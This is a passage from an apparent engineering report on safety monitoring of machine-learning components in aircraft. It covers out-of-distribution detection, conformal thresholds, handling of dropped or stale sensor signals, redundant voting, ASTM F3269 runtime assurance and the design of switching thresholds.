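Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12 and 10 for two classes give the same 88% confidence as scores of 2 and 0. The energies of the two pairs differ, at −12.1 and −2.1. If familiar images usually produce scores around 12, the weak scores in the second case are a sign, not visible in the confidence, that the image may be unfamiliar.

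Both methods rely on unfamiliar inputs producing weak or undecided scores, but Hein and colleagues show that this can fail when inputs are far from a network's training data. Calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, does not help, because engineers do it on familiar data. Cima and colleagues suggest ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models, because different models probably react differently to an unfamiliar input. A monitor can then treat disagreement as a warning, but this requires running every model in the group.

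### Conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score and need a threshold. Conformal prediction supplies one with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply it to detected objects. Let $S$ be the score of a new input, with low values for unfamiliar ones, and let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the scores of familiar reference inputs. The rank is

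$$u=\frac{1+\text{number of references with } r_i\le S}{n+1}$$

The monitor rejects the input if $u$ is at most $\alpha$. With 999 references and $\alpha=1\%$, it rejects an input if at most nine references score as low or lower. A familiar input is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The smallest possible value of $u$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 references.

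The guarantee requires the new input and the references to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same if they are reordered. Successive images from one approach violate this condition, and references from the training set can violate it too, because the model has already adapted to them.

The guarantee also covers only the average false-alarm rate over all familiar inputs. Lee and colleagues used one threshold for all detected objects, set to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate ranged from 0.05% to 20.1%, depending on the object's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. Comparing each object only with similar ones, and correcting for the remaining effect of size, narrowed the range to 0.8% to 7.5%. A runway grows in the image throughout an approach, so with a single threshold, most false alarms could occur at one distance from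 the runway.

The guarantee does not cover inputs unlike the training data. A monitor that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of those inputs.

### Limits that better detectors cannot remove

Whether an image is unlike the training data depends on which features the monitor compares. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening photographs in steps. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but no step was an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. Strictly, only the training images are certain to be familiar.

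Reducing images to features also loses information. Cima and colleagues explain that if the features of the incoming images follow the wrong distribution, the images do too, but images from the wrong distribution can still have ordinary features.

Whether a value counts as rare depends on the scale. Suppose brightness $b$ has density $2b$ between 0 and 1, so dark images are rare. If engineers use $b^2$ instead, which contains the same information, the density is 1 everywhere, and no density threshold can single out the dark images.

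Using a model's internal features also affects which inputs a monitor can recognise as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on its features ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. On harder image sets, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and foreign images could not fully separate them, because the features lacked some of the necessary information. Low confidence has a different flaw, since it may only reflect ambiguity in a familiar input, such as an ordinary image in which a distant runway is hard to see.

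A generative model learns the distribution of whole images and can estimate how likely a new one is, but Li and colleagues point to repeated findings that such models assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to familiar ones. In a simple example of how this can happen, each image consists of 49,152 numbers, the size of the landing system's crop, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the average image, where every number is zero, and its natural logarithm there exceeds that of a typical sample by about 24,576, half the number of dimensions. The blank image therefore counts as far more likely than any training image, although the distribution practically never produces it.

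*SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to estimate how the log-density changes around the image. It combines the size of the log-density's slope with its curvature. In the normal example, the slope is zero at the blank image and large at a typical sample, so it separates the two even though the blank image has the higher density. The detector is nearly as accurate as the best diffusion-based ones and needs about a tenth of the computation.

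No such improvement gives a guarantee against every foreign input. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that a monitor rejects, $P$ the familiar distribution and $Q$ a foreign one. Then

$$Q(R)\le P(R)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where the total variation $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the total variation 0.2, no monitor that judges single inputs can catch more than 21% of the foreign ones. A monitor trained only on familiar data may do much worse, because all the foreign inputs could lie in the region it accepts. In the language of learning theory, OOD detection is not learnable against all possible foreign distributions. A promised detection rate always depends on an assumption about how foreign inputs will differ, such as blur reducing the number of edges.

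### Refusing inputs that the model would get right

Guérin and colleagues make the more basic argument that OOD detection is a poor proxy for finding the model's errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every foreign image and accepts every familiar one, and counted the errors it caught across 27 foreign image sets and two network designs. When the foreign images showed new classes of object, so that every answer about them was wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, such as blurred ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors also changed when Guérin and colleagues scored them on catching errors instead of detecting foreign data.

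The mix of images in such tests probably makes OOD detectors look more effective than they would be in operation. If a model errs on 5% of familiar images and on all foreign ones, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of both. If only one image in a thousand is foreign, as might be the case in regular operation, the same detector catches about 2%.

The part of the objection about rejected correct answers has a good reply. Test scores provide no evidence about inputs unlike the training data, so nobody could have known in advance that the model's answer would be right. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) note in *phepy* that the model's error on such inputs is potentially unbounded. Dario and colleagues call refusal in such cases a precautionary principle, and they accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because they expect these to be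 rare.

Refusing unfamiliar inputs makes sense when the aircraft has another safe way to land. The refusal can be temporary, since engineers can later test the model under the refused condition. But this precaution does not help with errors on familiar inputs, which an OOD monitor accepts by design. Engineers should therefore judge any check on the model's answers by the errors it catches.

### Detectors for objects in 2025 and 2026

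Most of these methods come from image classification, which gives each image one label. A runway detector draws a box around each object it finds, so the monitor has to check each box. The standard benchmark for this task contains no aviation images. Lee and colleagues used it in November 2026 to compare monitors for a detector trained on everyday photographs or on driving scenes. The unknown objects came from COCO photographs. In the table, each monitor accepts 95% of the detections in familiar images. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor rates a random unknown object as stranger than a random known one.

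| Monitor | Everyday: unknowns accepted | Everyday: ranking score | Driving: unknowns accepted | Driving: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72% | 83% | 81% | 76% |
| Energy | 57% | 84% | 60% | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97% | 58% | 57% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 85% | 43% | 90% |
| VOS (detector retrained with artificial outliers) | 46% | 90% | 46% | 87% |
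| SAFE (small extra network that reads internal features) | 51% | 79% | 24% | 92% |
| PLUM (Lee and colleagues' method) | 44% | 91% | 24% | 95% |

The best monitor for everyday photographs still accepts 44% of the unknown objects. PLUM is a Mahalanobis distance that reads a layer before the parts of the detector that exist only to recognise the known classes, and it compares each box with others of similar size. The table shows that its average ranking score on everyday photographs dropped from 93% to 65% when Lee and colleagues moved the method to the layer just before the final scores. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis that networks discard unneeded information, but it also suggests that much of that information is still available earlier in the network.

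Some of the success may have little to do with the objects. Lee and colleagues ran PLUM on patches of background without any detected object, where a monitor that judges only objects should score 50%. When the images with unknown objects came from another collection, OpenImages, PLUM scored 73.5% on these patches, so it partly recognised the source of the pictures. Testing an airborne monitor with familiar images from one camera and foreign images from another could inflate its score in the same way.

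*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports deeper problems with the benchmark. Some images that should contain no known classes show people or dining tables, which the detector was trained to recognize. More seriously, a monitor of this type can check only objects the detector has found. In one part of the benchmark, the detector found nothing in 59% of the images, and the usual scores ignore those images. Montoya and colleagues cleaned the data and counted the unknown objects that each combination of detector and monitor correctly identified. On average, the combinations identified about 14% of the objects similar to known classes. For the least similar objects, the average was about 3% with monitors that use the detector's final scores and about 9% with monitors that use its internal features.

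The detector's design also limits which monitors can be used. Montoya and colleagues could not link the internal features of YOLOv8, a fast detector, to individual objects, so for that detector they tested only monitors that use the final scores. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give any monitor more candidates to check, but also more false detections to remove. If a landing system misses the runway completely, there is no box to check, and only a monitor that analyzes the whole image can flag the input.

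## Missing, stale and interrupted signals

Range checks and image monitors assess data that have reached the software. When data stop arriving, the software must detect the gap and select what the ML constituent receives instead. Signal dropout is a temporary loss of input data, and a check that detects one form of it can miss another.

| Form | Example | Usual check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
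| Absent | The unit that sends altitude loses power | Timeout | Another unit keeps resending the last value |
| Late | An image arrives 400 ms after capture | Timestamp | A wrong timestamp |
| Frozen | A wind vane sticks at 4 degrees | Stuck-value test | A stuck vane with electrical noise |
| Intermittent | A loose connector passes one reading in ten | Share of readings received | Short gaps at a critical moment |
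| Flagged invalid | A radio altimeter is above its working range | Status bits | A fault that the sender's self-test misses |

### Status bits, message age and stuck values

Many avionics units exchange data over buses built to the ARINC 429 standard. Each message is a 32-bit word that includes a label identifying the quantity, such as radio altitude, 19 bits of data, and two bits, called the sign/status matrix, that describe the data's validity. For a binary number, 11 means normal operation, 01 means the sender has no valid value to report, 10 means a self-test and 00 means a failure. For a set of on/off signals, however, 00 means normal operation and 11 means a failure. Software that applied the codes for the wrong data type would accept words from a failed unit and discard good ones.

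The last bit is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the word contains an odd number of ones. A parity check detects one flipped bit but not two. UEI's *ARINC 429 tutorial* recommends that testers send words with wrong parity, wrong status codes and out-of-range data to see how the receiving system responds.

A status code helps only while the sender can transmit. When a unit loses power, the receiver's memory may still hold the last word the unit sent, including a code for normal operation. The receiver therefore also needs a timeout, for example 150 ms for a value due every 50 ms.

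On newer aircraft, many units share a network whose switches can delay or drop messages. Senders typically number their messages and add a checksum. If message 41 follows message 39, message 40 is missing, and a wrong checksum shows that the content was corrupted. Neither check detects an old reading that a sender has put into a new, correctly numbered message.

The age check can itself fail. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) concerns the Boeing 787, which could lose its monitoring for stale data after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, the aircraft could be left with no check on message age and no warning. The FAA (2020) told other aviation authorities that the network carries airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine data. The directive requires operators to switch the aircraft's power off and on at regular intervals.

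Software can calculate a reading's age from its timestamp if the timestamp is right. About 54 seconds into the sixth flight of Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars, the navigation system lost a single camera image, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. According to NASA, the conventional navigation program then kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter began to oscillate strongly. It still landed safely, within about 5 m of the intended spot. On an aircraft that takes six images a second and flies at 70 knots, a timestamp that is off by one image shifts each position estimate by 6 m.

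Frozen data arrive on time and in range, so timing and range checks miss them. *TDANet* (2024) uses fault data based on flights of a small fixed-wing aircraft, including cases that represent a stuck angle-of-attack or sideslip vane. A stuck-value test checks whether a signal's normal noise is missing. Suppose an altimeter rounds to the nearest foot and has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 ft. At a steady height, three successive readings agree about 2.3% of the time, but ten agree only about once in seven million, so ten identical readings are good evidence of a fault. The test is weaker for a smoothed signal, which may repeat when nothing is wrong. Comparing related signals also helps. If the aircraft pitches up sharply and the measured angle of attack stays at exactly 4 degrees, the vane has probably stuck.

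A timeout that restarts with each valid reading can fail to detect intermittent data. If a reading is due 20 times a second and the timeout is two seconds, one reading every 1.9 seconds keeps the signal valid, although 37 of every 38 readings are missing. Counting the readings received over the last few seconds reveals the loss.

### Why a learned function needs a filler

Unlike conventional code, a neural network has no branch for a missing signal unless engineers build one around it. Its first layer computes sums of the form

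$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b$$

and some number has to take the place of each missing $x_i$.

If the software stores a missing radio altitude as 0 ft, the model receives the same altitude input as it would on the ground. A learned landing function might then reduce thrust at 500 ft. The software cannot detect the error from the value alone, because every landing in the training data ends near 0 ft.

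The filler's meaning also depends on where the software inserts it. Engineers usually standardise inputs by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With a mean of 1,000 ft and a standard deviation of 500 ft, a zero inserted before this step becomes −2, which means 0 ft, while a zero inserted afterwards means 1,000 ft. Both altitudes can lie inside the ODD, in which case a monitor that checks the input after filling accepts both. The monitor therefore has to check the signal's status and age before the software fills the gap. A filler such as −9,999 ft is easier to catch, but if the monitor misses it, standardisation turns it into about −22, far outside anything the model saw in training.

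Designers can add a flag input that is 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is missing, but this only works if the training data contain gaps. If the flag is always 1 during training, its weight acts as part of the constant $b$, and training does not determine the weight's value separately. The first gap in operation then shifts the sum by an arbitrary amount.

### Holding the last value

The simplest remedy is to repeat the last valid reading. An aircraft descending at 700 ft per minute loses 11.7 ft each second, so after two seconds the stored altitude is about 23 ft too high. That error may not matter much at 1,000 ft, but it is almost half the height at 50 ft, where a pilot begins to raise the nose for touchdown.

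The longest permissible hold depends on the error that the model tolerates, $e_m$, the sensor's own error, $e_s$, the fastest rate at which the signal can change, $r$, and the time that another function needs to take over, $t_s$:

$$T_{\max}=\frac{e_m-e_s}{r}-t_s$$

With a tolerance of 20 ft, a sensor error of 5 ft and a takeover time of half a second, the hold may last 0.8 seconds at 700 ft per minute but only 0.1 seconds at 1,500 ft per minute. Both times start at the last valid measurement, so the delay before a timeout expires uses up part of the hold. Engineers have to establish the tolerance $e_m$ by testing the model with held values, because a learned function may tolerate a 20 ft error in one part of its domain and not in another.

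A hold can also corrupt quantities that the software calculates from the signal. During the gap, a climb rate computed from successive altitudes is zero. When the signal returns after two seconds, the altitude reading drops by 23 ft in a single step. At 20 readings a second, the software would calculate a descent of 28,000 ft per minute and might pass that rate to the model.

### Estimating the signal from other sensors

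If vertical speed is still available, the software can multiply it by the elapsed time and add the result to the last altitude. A vertical speed error of 100 ft per minute leads to an altitude error of 3.3 ft after two seconds, instead of 23 ft. Radio altitude also depends on the ground, though. At 70 knots over a 5% upward slope, the terrain rises by about 12 ft in the same two seconds, which an estimate based on vertical speed does not include.

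A Kalman filter, the standard tool for such estimates, alternates between predicting the next state and correcting it with measurements. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) recounts a result by Sinopoli and colleagues, who showed that the filter's uncertainty can grow without limit if too many measurements are missing. For a single quantity whose error grows by a factor $a$ at each step, a missed measurement multiplies the variance by $a^2$. If each measurement goes missing independently with probability $p$, the average variance stays finite only if

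$$p\,a^2<1$$

With $a=1.1$, the filter can lose up to 83% of measurements and still keep its error finite, and with $a=1.5$ it can lose up to 44%. Staying within these limits is a minimum requirement, since a finite error can still be too large for a landing.

Learned estimators can recover signals for which no simple formula exists. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, trained a network to calculate speed and angle of attack from vibrations in a vehicle's skin. In wind-tunnel tests, the mean error was below 2.27 m/s (0.21%) for speed and 0.44 degrees (about 8%) for angle of attack. The speed error figures imply speeds near 1,100 m/s, far above those of an airliner. The test data came from the middle of the same 16 runs that supplied the training data, so the results give little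 evidence of how the network would perform in new conditions.

*A brain-inspired information fusion method for enhancing robot GPS outages navigation* (2026) used a network on a wheeled robot to limit the drift of inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations. By the end of one GPS outage, the network had reduced the position error by 90% in the east direction and 85.5% in the north. An airborne version would be an ML constituent, so it would need its own ODD and monitoring.

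No estimator can recover information that the remaining sensors lack. *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) compares learned controllers trained with different inputs for a drone whose camera records changes in brightness. The success rate stayed at 100% without the rotation rate, because the camera also registers rotation. It fell to 80% without the speed of travel, because a single camera cannot determine absolute scale. It fell to 70% without either, and to 50% without any information on the drone's state.

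### Masking signals and training with gaps

Masking replaces a missing signal with a fixed neutral value. The model must learn during training to work without the signal. The fullest description of the method is for a controller from fusion research. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) masks each of 114 sensor channels with a probability of 30% and keeps the same channels masked for a whole training episode. The software inserts zeros after standardisation, so a masked channel takes its average value. It also multiplies the remaining channels by $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, to preserve the overall strength of the input. The controller receives no flag for missing channels, yet it performs almost as well as one trained for a specific set of sensors.

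Training with gaps can also make a model worse. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) tested a robot arm on six tasks, five times each. A model trained with random gaps failed at many tasks even when every sensor worked. One trained with gaps targeted at particular inputs succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 14 for a model trained without gaps. When the robot lost all camera images in a random 10% of its decision steps, the targeted model again succeeded 15 times, while the model trained without gaps succeeded less often than before. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the targeted model's success rate runs from about 33% to 67%, so a moderate drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

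The method used to fill gaps also matters. *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) tested three methods when predicting the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines: zeros, interpolation and each channel's training average. The experiment deleted 3.33%, 6.67% or 10% of the data, either as scattered values or as whole sensor channels. The average worked best. The root-mean-square prediction error stayed below 20 flight cycles, compared with an average of 11.4 on complete data. Whole missing channels did less harm than scattered gaps, perhaps because other channels carried similar information. But filling a missing channel with its average makes a worn engine look like an average one on that channel, which could hide deterioration that maintenance staff need to find.

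Short interruptions may have little effect even without special training. In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to keep a target in the centre of its camera's view. Dropping the target's measured position and distance with a probability of 20% at each time step changed the reward, a combined score for tracking and stable flight, by less than 2%. Adding strong noise to the same measurements cut the reward by 25% to 27%, so removing a badly corrupted reading may be safer than using it, although the two tests aren't equally severe. With independent losses, only 4% of gaps last three steps or more, and Jamwal and Chebrolu leave long losses and delayed data to future work.

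Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, tested longer gaps on a simulated ground robot. The robot's network uses wiring copied from a fruit fly's brain and receives two camera images and a lidar scan, which measures distances with a laser. The software replaced lost images with zeros.

| Camera images | Robot reached its goal |
|---|---|
| Always available | 96.6% |
| Missing for 1 second in every 4 | 93.6% |
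| Missing for 2 seconds in every 4 | 89.6% |
| Never available | 64.6% |

This network trained without gaps, while two conventional networks trained with missing cameras and lidar. Even so, no competing network exceeded 84.4% with one-second gaps or 73.6% with two-second gaps. Training with gaps evidently doesn't guarantee that a model handles them better than one with a different design. The same robot succeeded in 91.6% of runs without its right camera and 73.4% without its left, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi could not explain the difference. Here, testing the loss of one camera would not have shown the effect of losing the other.

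Software must also detect a failure before it can mask the right signal. *M3F-UAV* (2026) adds a small network that classifies each sensor's input as normal or failed, and suppresses the failed inputs before the main model combines the rest. For cameras, the training examples of failure were completely covered images. A detector trained this way may not react to a lens half covered with ice.

### Switching models or giving no output

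Designers can switch to a second model that never uses the missing signal, instead of training one model to handle every gap. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's results give this approach some support. With both cameras working, switching off the lidar reduced the success rate from 96.6% to 83.8%, while a similar network trained without lidar reached 95.2%. They trained each network only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

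The main drawback is the number of models. Five signals that can fail in any combination would require 32 models, or six if the designers plan only for single failures. Each model needs its own ODD, tests and monitor. The fusion experiment has 114 channels, which makes separate models impractical, so a single model trained on data with many different gaps is attractive.

For some signals, neither retraining nor switching helps. When Jamwal and Chebrolu retrained their controller without the drone's own velocity, rotation and direction of gravity, the share of flights that lasted to the time limit fell from 97.1% to 4.4%. A controller without the camera data kept flying in every test but tracked the target poorly. A sensible design could therefore continue to stabilise the drone after losing the camera, but would have to hand over control after losing the motion data. When the target is not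 visible, their conventional controllers likewise drop the terms that follow it and keep only those that steady the drone.

The last option is to give no output. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, describe a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A filter in front of each of its three networks blocks unsuitable images, and the network then produces no output. Paul and colleagues rate the loss of data from all three networks as catastrophic, the same as misleading data, because the aircraft is already rolling and still needs steering. In the Daedalean study, however, lost guidance with an alert was a minor failure because there was another way to land.

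A constituent that gives no output also leaves a gap in the next unit's input. The constituent should therefore send an explicit "no computed data" code instead of leaving its last answer on the bus.

### Models with memory

Many flight functions use past inputs, so a gap in a signal can still affect them after the signal returns. How long the effect lasts depends on the type of memory. The controller in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives the last 32 observations at every step. One bad observation can affect 32 outputs before it leaves the window, and a gap of ten steps can affect 41.

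A recurrent network instead keeps an internal state and updates it with each input, so its memory has no fixed cutoff. The drone controller in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no direct measurement of velocity or position, so it infers both from past observations through an internal state of 64 numbers. Errors in such a state can persist. If the drone drifts 0.4 m during a gap in its inputs, the network can use later motion data to work out how far the drone has moved since the gap, but not to recover the missing 0.4 m.

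Filters can limit the damage. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) smooths a learned wind estimate over a time constant of three seconds before the controller uses it. Without further protection, an estimate that is wrong by 10 m/s for one second would move the smoothed value by

$$10\left(1-e^{-1/3}\right)\approx 2.8\ \text{m/s}$$

The error would then take another ten seconds to fall below 0.1 m/s. The filter therefore reduces its step whenever a new value differs from the smoothed one by more than three times the usual amount. This also slows the filter's response to a real gust, and it doesn't protect against a plausible filler value close to the current one.

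Resetting the internal state removes the contamination, but the model then has to start again in mid-flight, and its training may have included only starts from rest. A recurrent network's first outputs can be unreliable, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi exclude an initial "burn-in" period from the training loss. After a reset, the software should supply valid inputs for a tested number of steps before using any of the model's output.

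Alternatively, the software can save the state regularly and, after a fault, return to a copy saved before the first bad reading. If a stuck-value test takes half a second to detect the fault, the newest safe copy is at least half a second old by then. The software should replay the valid inputs received since that copy was saved or correct for the aircraft's movement.

### Signals that disappear for a reason

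Random gaps are a poor model of many real signal losses. For example, ice can block the probes that measure airspeed, as it did on Air France Flight 447, so the signal disappears when conditions are already unusual.

Suppose an aircraft spends 1% of its flying time in icing conditions and loses airspeed 5% of the time there, but only 0.01% of the time elsewhere. The probability that the aircraft is in icing when airspeed disappears is

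$$\frac{0.01\times0.05}{0.01\times0.05+0.99\times0.0001}\approx 83\%$$

Suppose a model that works without airspeed errs on 2% of inputs in ordinary air and 40% in icing. If testers delete airspeed at random from recorded flights, only 1% of the gaps fall in icing, and they measure an error rate of about 2.4%. When airspeed is actually lost in flight, the error rate is about 34%, because most of those losses occur in icing.

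The experiments on engines, drones and ground robots described above removed data at random or on a fixed schedule, so they measured only tolerance to the missing data itself. A more realistic test would remove airspeed mainly from flights in icing and keep the changes that ice causes in the other signals. Those changes also limit how well the missing airspeed can be estimated from other signals, because ice that blocks one probe can also block its neighbours and jam the vane that measures angle of attack.

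The loss of a signal is also evidence about flight conditions. If the airspeed signal drops out in cloud at −5 °C, icing is a likely cause. When the ODD excludes icing, the software should stop using the model, even if the model has learned to work without airspeed.

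## What happens after an input is rejected

When a monitor rejects a blurred image, the aircraft keeps moving and other functions may still need the ML constituent's output. Adjudication is the logic that turns one or more rejections into an action, which can range from skipping one image to ending the flight.

| Action | Example | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Discard one input | Skip a blurred image and extrapolate from the last good one | The old estimate is still accurate enough |
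| Substitute another source | Read altitude from a second altimeter | The second source does not share the fault |
| Passivate the output | Remove the guidance from the pilot's display | Nothing depends on the output at that moment |
| Switch to a recovery function | Let a conventional autopilot fly | The recovery function works in the present conditions |
| Alert the crew | Tell the pilot to continue by eye or by radio guidance | The pilot has the time, information and training to take over |
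| Leave the operation | Go around, divert or end the flight | The aircraft can still leave safely |

Most designs combine several of these actions. A landing aid might skip one or two bad images, then remove its guidance and alert the pilot, who goes around if the runway is not in sight.

Passivating an output means stopping it from having any effect. This takes more than setting it to zero, because zero can be a valid value. On a landing display, zero deviation means the aircraft is exactly on course. A steering command of zero centres the nose wheel, which is the wrong command for an aircraft drifting towards the runway's edge. The software has to disconnect the output or mark it as invalid, and every unit that receives a marked value has to respond to the mark.

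EASA does not require passivation, but its guidance lists it, with recovery through a traditional backup system, as an option for applicants who cannot fully explain a model or fully meet its development objectives. The guidance also suggests letting users switch a function off if wrong outputs would distract them.

Passivation alone may not be enough when an input lies outside the ODD. EASA expects applicants to need some combination of monitoring, functions that keep the constituent performing as intended outside the ODD, and functions that keep the system safe outside its wider operational domain. In Kaakai and colleagues' example of a take-off below sea level, the constituent must still provide an output to the aircraft after the software stops using the model. Outside the operational domain, nobody expects the intended function to continue, and EASA relies on alerts and procedures instead.

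### Voting among redundant sources

Substitution is easiest when the aircraft carries three sensors for the same quantity. The software can then use the median of their readings, a method called mid-value selection. If three altimeters read 1,002, 1,005 and 4,000 ft, the median is 1,005 ft, while the average is 2,002 ft. One faulty sensor cannot move the median outside the range of the two good readings, so the software does not have to identify which sensor is faulty.

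Designers usually add a check that removes a sensor if it stays too far from the median for too long. With two sensors left, the software can still detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is wrong. With one left, it has no other reading to compare against.

The median fails when two sensors share a fault. If ice blocks two airspeed probes and the readings are 275, 80 and 75 knots, the median is 80 and the only correct reading looks like the faulty one. Suppose each probe fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the three fail in the same hour is about

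$$3\times(10^{-4})^2=3\times10^{-8}$$

If 1% of each probe's failures come from a cause that blocks all three, that cause adds $10^{-6}$ per hour, more than 30 times as much as independent failures do. Adding a fourth identical probe would hardly change the total.

Redundant models offer little protection if they fail on the same inputs. If three runway detectors each err on 1% of images independently, at least two err together on about 0.03%. If all three learned from the same daytime images, they may fail on the same night images, and a majority vote then offers almost no protection. EASA therefore tells applicants who duplicate a function to make sure they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the copies' errors are uncorrelated.

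### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a component of unproven reliability operate while assured components check it and can replace it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the simplex architecture, proposed in 1998, in which a simple, dependable controller protects a high-performance one. The current form for aviation is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but notes that it may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft.

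The complex function is the component that lacks conventional assurance, such as a neural network. A safety monitor continuously evaluates the behaviour of that function, of the larger system around it, or of both. When the monitor detects misbehaviour, it commands a switch to change from the complex function's output to that of a recovery function, which keeps the larger system in a safe state. The monitor, switch and recovery function are assured, and an input manager validates the data they use. A person can serve as the recovery function, or even as the complex function.

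In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the switch hands control to a conventional recovery function. As a further backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only where it has coverage, which ASTM defines as the part of the operational domain in which both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist. If the recovery function for a camera-based landing aid needs a radio landing beam, the system has no coverage at airports without one. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend that designers either add another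 recovery function or prohibit operation there.

Input checks can be added to this architecture, but they change when the architecture acts. Torens and colleagues point out that its monitor supervises outputs, and that there is little literature on protecting the inputs of the complex function. The task of ASTM's input manager is to supply assured data to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so it does not by itself stop a corrupted image from reaching the neural network.

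An output check works well for a flight controller because a bad command soon moves the aircraft towards a limit that the monitor can measure. It works less well for a network that looks for people on a landing site, because "no people" is a normal output and nothing about the aircraft's motion shows when it is wrong. Torens and colleagues therefore extend the architecture with ODD and out-of-distribution monitors that can trigger the switch before a wrong answer has any effect. They also cite a taxiing system by He, Schumann and colleagues that checks for degraded performance and then switches to either another neural network or a conventional controller.

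Software with several monitors needs a rule for handling conflicting demands. A geofence monitor may call for a left turn while a terrain monitor calls for a climb straight ahead. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the safety monitor has to send the switch one unambiguous selection, based on clear priorities, but the standard leaves the priorities to the designer. They list this arbitration among the problems that need more research.

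### Where to place the switching point

ASTM separates two limits. The predefined bounds are the limits that the system must not cross, and crossing one counts as a failure of the runtime assurance itself. The trigger threshold lies inside them and leaves the recovery function room to act. For a drone that flies towards a geofence at speed $v$ and brakes at a rate $a$ after a total delay $t$, the threshold must lie at least this far from the fence:

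$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The delay includes reading the sensors, reaching a decision and starting the recovery function. With half a second of delay and braking at 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 30 m at 10 m/s but less than 9 m at 5 m/s. A fixed threshold of 30 m would be needlessly strict at 5 m/s, and ASTM allows thresholds that vary in flight.

A warning threshold should be farther from the fence. If a remote pilot needs five seconds to respond, the warning for an aircraft flying at 10 m/s has to come 50 m earlier, at 80 m from the fence.

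Many inputs are rejected without warning. An aircraft can enter a fog bank between one image and the next, and a camera can fail suddenly. The recovery function must therefore be able to take over from any state in which the model might be operating, including a steep turn.

A single threshold also causes chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth. In the earlier height example, the monitor rejected readings above 43.8 m and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 m. If a drone hovers at exactly 43.8 m, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. At five independent readings a second, the monitor switches between accepting and rejecting 2.5 times a second on average. Each switch can jolt the aircraft if the two functions issue different commands.

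Hysteresis prevents most of this by using a lower threshold for the return. For example, the software could return to the model only after a reading below 37.6 m, just over three standard deviations lower, which the hovering drone produces about once every 200 seconds. Requiring several low readings in a row makes mistaken returns even rarer. The drawback is that a drone at a true height of 40 m may use either the model or the recovery function, depending on its earlier height.

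### Waiting for more than one rejection

A persistence rule waits for several rejections before it changes the source of control. Take a camera that delivers 15 images a second, or 54,000 an hour, and a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 100. Acting on every rejection would cause 540 false alarms an hour. If errors are independent, the expected number of three-image windows in which the monitor wrongly rejects every image is

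$$54{,}000\times0.01^3\approx0.05\ \text{per hour}$$

or one in about 19 hours. But successive images look alike, so whatever confuses the monitor once will probably confuse it again. If each rejection makes the next one 50% likely, the figure becomes

$$54{,}000\times0.01\times0.5\times0.5=135\ \text{per hour}$$

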